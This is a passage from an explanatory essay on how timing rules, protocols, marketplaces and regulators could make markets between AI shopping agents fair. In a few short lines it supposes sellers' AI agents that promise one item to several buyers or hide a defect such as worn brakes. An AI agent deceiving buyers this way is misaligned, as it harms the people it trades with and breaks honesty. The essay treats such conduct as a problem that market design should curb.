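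Without a rule for who gets an item, the faster agent probably will, because ordinary shop software sells to whoever completes checkout first. If the shop across town uses UCP and has one $240 bicycle left, two agents could both open a checkout at noon. The student's agent reasons for 251 seconds and its rival for 6. The rival completes its purchase, the shop's software marks the bicycle as sold, and the student's agent gets an out-of-stock error with almost six hours left on its checkout. UCP doesn't require this outcome, and the shop could instead hold the bicycle for whoever opened a checkout first, or draw lots.

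The Universal Commerce Protocol lets its governing body or any company publish an extension to the checkout, so adding a timing rule wouldn't require a new protocol. An extension for scarce goods could state when offers open and close, whose clock is used, how the seller breaks ties, how long it holds stock and what a cancellation costs. It would apply only when both the business and the agent supported it.

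If a specification doesn't cover withdrawing an offer, contract law usually does. In the United States, a seller can normally withdraw an offer until the buyer accepts it. But if a merchant promises in a signed document to keep an offer open, it can't withdraw the offer during that time, up to three months. A signed checkout with an expiry date might count as such a promise, depending on its wording. Stating that the price is firm until a given time would avoid disputes between agents over whether it does.

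### Marketplaces and their own agents

Marketplaces could introduce timing rules soonest, because they already run the clock and the server. eBay changed its closing rule in Australia without waiting for a law or a standard. A marketplace can also exclude agents that break its rules, which a standards body can't do.

A marketplace that sets timing rules may have different interests from its users. If it has its own shopping agent, it could give that agent earlier notice of new listings or run it on a computer next to the marketplace's server. Outsiders would see only that the agent was very fast.

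Retailers already differ widely in how they treat AI agents. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that the shopping channel QVC lets agents complete purchases. Tapestry sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents out of its own checkout. When a shopper picks a Walmart product in Google's Gemini, Walmart's agent, Sparky, takes over the basket. Amazon blocks outside agents while it builds its own.

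Amazon's position is awkward because it also helps develop UCP. Its Alexa+ agent can buy from other merchants, and Amazon's instructions to those merchants follow UCP's formats and let them control stock and prices. So Amazon wants access for its agent that it doesn't give to other companies' agents. It has little commercial reason to change, since shoppers still completed 59.7% of their most recent AI-assisted purchases on its website, according to PYMNTS.

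Marketplaces may be legally able to ban outside agents, which would make timing rules for those agents irrelevant. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose agent shops through users' Amazon accounts. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to stop, reasoning that a user's permission is not the same as Amazon's. An appeals court soon put the order on hold. If courts adopt the judge's reasoning, a marketplace could set any terms for admitting outside agents, including terms that favour its own agent.

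Marketplaces have good reasons to restrict some agents. A draw is only fair if a broker can't enter it many times. UCP lets any agent with a published profile approach a business without registering first, and the profile identifies the agent's operator but doesn't show how many people the agent represents. AP2's signed mandates could help if the marketplace could check that each came from a different person.

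### Who else could enforce a rule?

The companies that make buyers' agents could, without anyone's permission, have them wait ten seconds and compare quotes by default. One update could change how millions of people shop. In the repair example, if every buyer takes the first quote, the slowest shop gains $18 per request by becoming the fastest. If 80% of buyers' agents wait, its average gain falls to $3.60, and a faster system may no longer be worth buying.

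Agent makers can fix a buyer's bias towards the first proposal by having the agent wait for others. This doesn't work when many buyers want the same bicycle, because an agent that waits loses it to one that doesn't. Only the seller or the marketplace can stop that race, and agent makers may not want it to stop, since some charge extra for faster service.

Standards bodies can't make anyone adopt a rule, even if they make it easy to adopt. OpenAI, for example, narrowed its use of ACP to product discovery in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Lumar's *ACP*, a page by a website-testing company, reports that an October check found no merchant or platform publishing the protocol's new discovery file. Shoppers would also have to rely on businesses to propose a rule in their interest, since all the developers and supporters that UCP lists on its website are companies.

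Regulators can compel a marketplace to follow a rule, and financial regulators already supervise clocks, delays and auction design. Consumer and competition law covers shopping agents less directly. The EU's Digital Markets Act bars the largest platforms from ranking their own products more favourably than rivals', but it is less clear whether giving an agent a half-second head start counts as ranking. In March 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority published guidance that makes businesses as responsible for how their AI agents deal with customers as for how their employees do, which would matter if a shop's agent lied about when an offer expired. The US law against ticket bots protects a seller's queue but doesn't require the queue to be fair. No law or official guidance from 2025 or 2026 appears to set a timing rule for negotiating agents in general.

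Setting the same time window for every market by law would probably be a mistake, since ten seconds is trivial when selling a bicycle and far too long when trading a share. A more useful law would require each marketplace to publish how it orders offers, keep signed receipts, and apply the same delays to its own agents as to everyone else's. Regulators could check all three without deciding how long a window should last. Marketplaces, which know their goods, would still choose their own timing rules, and outsiders could detect cheating.

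### Market rules as part of alignment

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as people intend, mostly by changing the systems themselves. *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment* (Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić, 2026) argues that this isn't enough in a market. Agents that learn from experience will learn what the market rewards, so if the rules reward speed, delay or manipulation, agents may turn to them even when no agent is faulty.

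The race for the bicycle supports this. An agent that buys within milliseconds is doing what its user wants, and so are its rivals. Making each agent more loyal to its user would make the race worse. Like the trading firms, the users face a prisoner's dilemma that no single agent can end.

Inverso and colleagues focus on what they call the market core, the rules for how orders enter, match, take priority and remain open. They want designers to write these rules as a mathematical model so that they can prove how the rules behave. In their own model, compatible buy and sell orders react to produce a trade, and a better order blocks a worse one from reacting. A designer could then prove that every trade respects priority, or that no possible trade is left undone. Unlike a simulation, a proof can cover every possible sequence of orders.

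The paper separates such guarantees from sniping and strategic delay, which depend on how agents respond to the rules. A continuous order book can follow its priority rule perfectly and still reward a race, so besides proofs, a designer needs economics and experiments to predict how agents will behave. The paper is a short position statement and tests no agents.

Better evidence comes from experiments that changed a rule or showed that one was missing. Ariely and colleagues made last-moment bidding much rarer just by changing how their auctions closed. In Wang and colleagues' second-hand markets, a rule that blocked a second acceptance would have stopped sellers' agents from promising one item to several buyers, whichever model the agents used.

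In an experiment by Gode and Sunder (1993), which both Inverso and colleagues and Aldridge cite, programs that made random bids but could not trade at a loss captured nearly as much of the available surplus as people did. They did much worse without that restriction. Aldridge cautions that AI agents running on the same model may all make the same mistake at once, whereas random traders make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out. A market that works well with random traders might therefore work badly with thousands of copies of one capable agent.

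Market rules are most effective against harms that come from timing and commitment, because the marketplace records both. They can't fully replace honest agents, because a marketplace that never inspects the bicycle being sold can't tell when the seller's agent is hiding worn brakes.

### Would users stay on a slower marketplace?

The main practical objection to timing rules is that users can leave a site that imposes them. If one site takes offers until the evening and another sells at once, impatient buyers will choose the second and sellers will follow them, so the first site could lose its customers even if it is fairer.

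It may lose the goods even if the seller uses both sites. Suppose the bicycle's seller lists it on an instant site, where a willing buyer turns up once an hour on average, and on a slower site that collects offers before it chooses. The bicycle is still available when the slower site's window closes with probability exp(−window ÷ one hour):

| Slower site's window | Chance the bicycle is still unsold |
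|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 99.7% |
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 1 hour | 37% |
| 6 hours | 0.2% |

A window can work alongside a site that sells instantly only if the window is short or the seller lists the bicycle nowhere else. For a popular concert, where buyers arrive every second, even a ten-second window would almost always close too late, so the promoter would have to sell every ticket through the draw. Promoters can require this because they control the supply, whereas an online marketplace for used goods usually can't stop its sellers from listing elsewhere.

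Slower share-trading venues, such as IEX and Europe's periodic auctions, have survived partly because of market-wide rules. US regulators decided that IEX's delay was too short to matter under the rule that protects the best displayed prices, so other exchanges couldn't ignore a better price there just because it was slower to reach. No similar rule requires a shopping agent to consider the best offer on a slower marketplace.

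Tomašev and colleagues suggest partly separating agents' markets from the rest of the economy, so that a crash among agents does less damage. But they note that the degree of separation depends on what everyone does, so no single company or user controls it. They expect that without coordination, agents will trade in an economy that nobody planned. A fair window also needs coordination if any seller can bypass it.

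AI agents could also make it easier for a slower marketplace to compete. A person may not bother to check a second site to save a few dollars, but an agent can check both and wait out a delay. If one hotel site used a ten-second delay to remove the $5 that sniping adds to the price of each night, an agent that compared final prices would send its user there, but one that bought the first acceptable room would miss the lower price.
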